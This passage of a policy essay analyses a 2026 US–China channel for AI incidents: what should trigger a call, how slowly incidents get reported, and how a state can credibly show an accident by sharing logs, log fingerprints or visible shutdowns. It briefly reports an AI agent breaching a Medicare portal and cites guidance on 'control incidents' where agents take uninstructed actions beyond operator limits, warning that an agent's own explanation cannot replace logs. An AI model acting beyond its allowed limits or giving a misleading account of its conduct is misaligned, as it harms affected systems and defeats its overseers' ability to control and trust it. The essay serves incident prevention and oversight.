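The newest channel has the same problem. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the plan. The Chinese version, summarised in Wang's (2026) *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, provides for a channel for "AI-related incidents".

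The two governments have stressed different dangers. Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and later said the wider dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. It is unclear whether "misuse", which suggests a person with bad intentions, also covers a program that acts without instructions.

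Neither side has defined what would trigger a call. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to report. Experts who spoke to VOA had different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought that any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

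All these thresholds assume that somebody knows AI was involved. Officers with blank warning screens would not know this, so their government might never use the channel. A safer trigger would be the effect of a failure, such as the loss of a warning system, whatever its cause. The two militaries have also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and such a failure might be better handled under that. Unless the governments decide in advance which channel to use for an unexplained fault, they could end up using neither.

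A government also cannot report an accident it has not heard about. Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report the most serious incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, which is far too slow for a crisis. There is no general federal duty to report. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a security company executive, OpenAI told Australia about its agent's breach of a Medicare portal 84 days after it happened.

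The Shenzhen meetings did little to fill these gaps. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and keeping AI under human control, but the Chinese account does not mention the incident channel. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not yet published its own account. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when reporters asked Trump what minimal safety measures for AI would involve, he said he and Xi had not discussed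 definitions.

There is still a good case for the channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that it does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also thought the channel would be easy to set up but questioned whether the governments would use it effectively, a doubt justified by China's record of leaving calls unanswered.

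### Making an admission of accident credible

Even a prompt call may fail to convince the victim that the incident was an accident, because a state that attacked on purpose can make the same claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the victim thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, and expects a government to claim an accident 90 per cent of the time after a real one and 60 per cent of the time after an attack. By Bayes' rule, the claim raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent. Silence lowers it to 20 per cent, so a government that has had an accident is still better off saying so.

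Evidence can be much more persuasive. If half of honest governments could supply a type of evidence and only 5 per cent of attackers could fake it, seeing it would raise the estimated probability that the event was an accident from 50 to about 91 per cent. But it is hard to find evidence that an honest government would be willing to reveal and an attacker could not easily fake.

Voluntary guidance from three US agencies offers some help. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to act, so the definition distinguishes agents that depart from their task on their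 own from those that follow an operator's order or have been hijacked.

The victim of an intrusion sees much the same damage in all three cases, so it has to rely on the operator's records. Under the guidance, organisations should collect, retain and analyse evidence, coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents and does not explain how one state could prove to another that nobody gave an order. But a government could apply the same practices to its own military software.

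Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard incident record that companies and countries could share. It would state what task the agent had, which tools it could use, what it did beyond the task, how the operator detected and stopped it, and whom it affected. The article warns that an agent's fluent explanation of its own conduct cannot replace network records and tool logs. TechRadar's contributor adds that the system an agent breaks into keeps its own log, which the agent did not write. The victim can compare that log with the shared record. A match would show that the sender has identified the right incident, but it would not prove innocence, because an attacker would know the same details.

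| What a government could share | What it would help to show | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The time, the place and the system involved | The government accepts that its system was responsible | Little, because the victim has its own records |
| The system's instructions and limits | Nobody ordered the action | The rules under which its forces fire |
| Fault reports written before the incident | The defect was real | A weakness in weapons still in service |
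| A digital fingerprint of the logs, and the relevant lines later | Nobody has altered the logs since | Little at first, more with each line released |
| A visible shutdown or withdrawal | It is not following up an attack | A temporary gap in its defences |

The fingerprint in the table is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. A government could hand over a log's fingerprint within minutes and decide later which parts of the log to release. This would prevent it from rewriting the log afterwards without detection, but the log could have been false from the start.

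After an accidental shootdown, a state's conduct may be the most persuasive evidence that it did not intend to attack. If its air-defence battery shoots down a rival's patrol aircraft, the state can switch off the battery's radar and keep its own aircraft on the ground, and the rival can observe both. These steps would set back an attacker more than an honest government, because the attacker would give up much of the advantage of striking first. The rival should still keep its own defences ready in case these steps are a trick.

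Governments could agree on the form of these notices before they need them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for encounters at sea. It would create a forum for sharing information about how armed forces use machine learning. Regular meetings would let each side learn what the other's ordinary accidents look like, so that governments would have some experience of judging notices before a crisis.

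The government with blank warning screens has the hardest message to send, because it most wants to hide the fact that would explain its behaviour. It could tell its rival that its bombers are dispersing as a precaution and that it has ordered no attack, without mentioning the screens. The rival might doubt this, but it could check whether the bombers stayed away from its borders. If they flew towards the strait, the message would make matters worse, because the government would appear to have lied.
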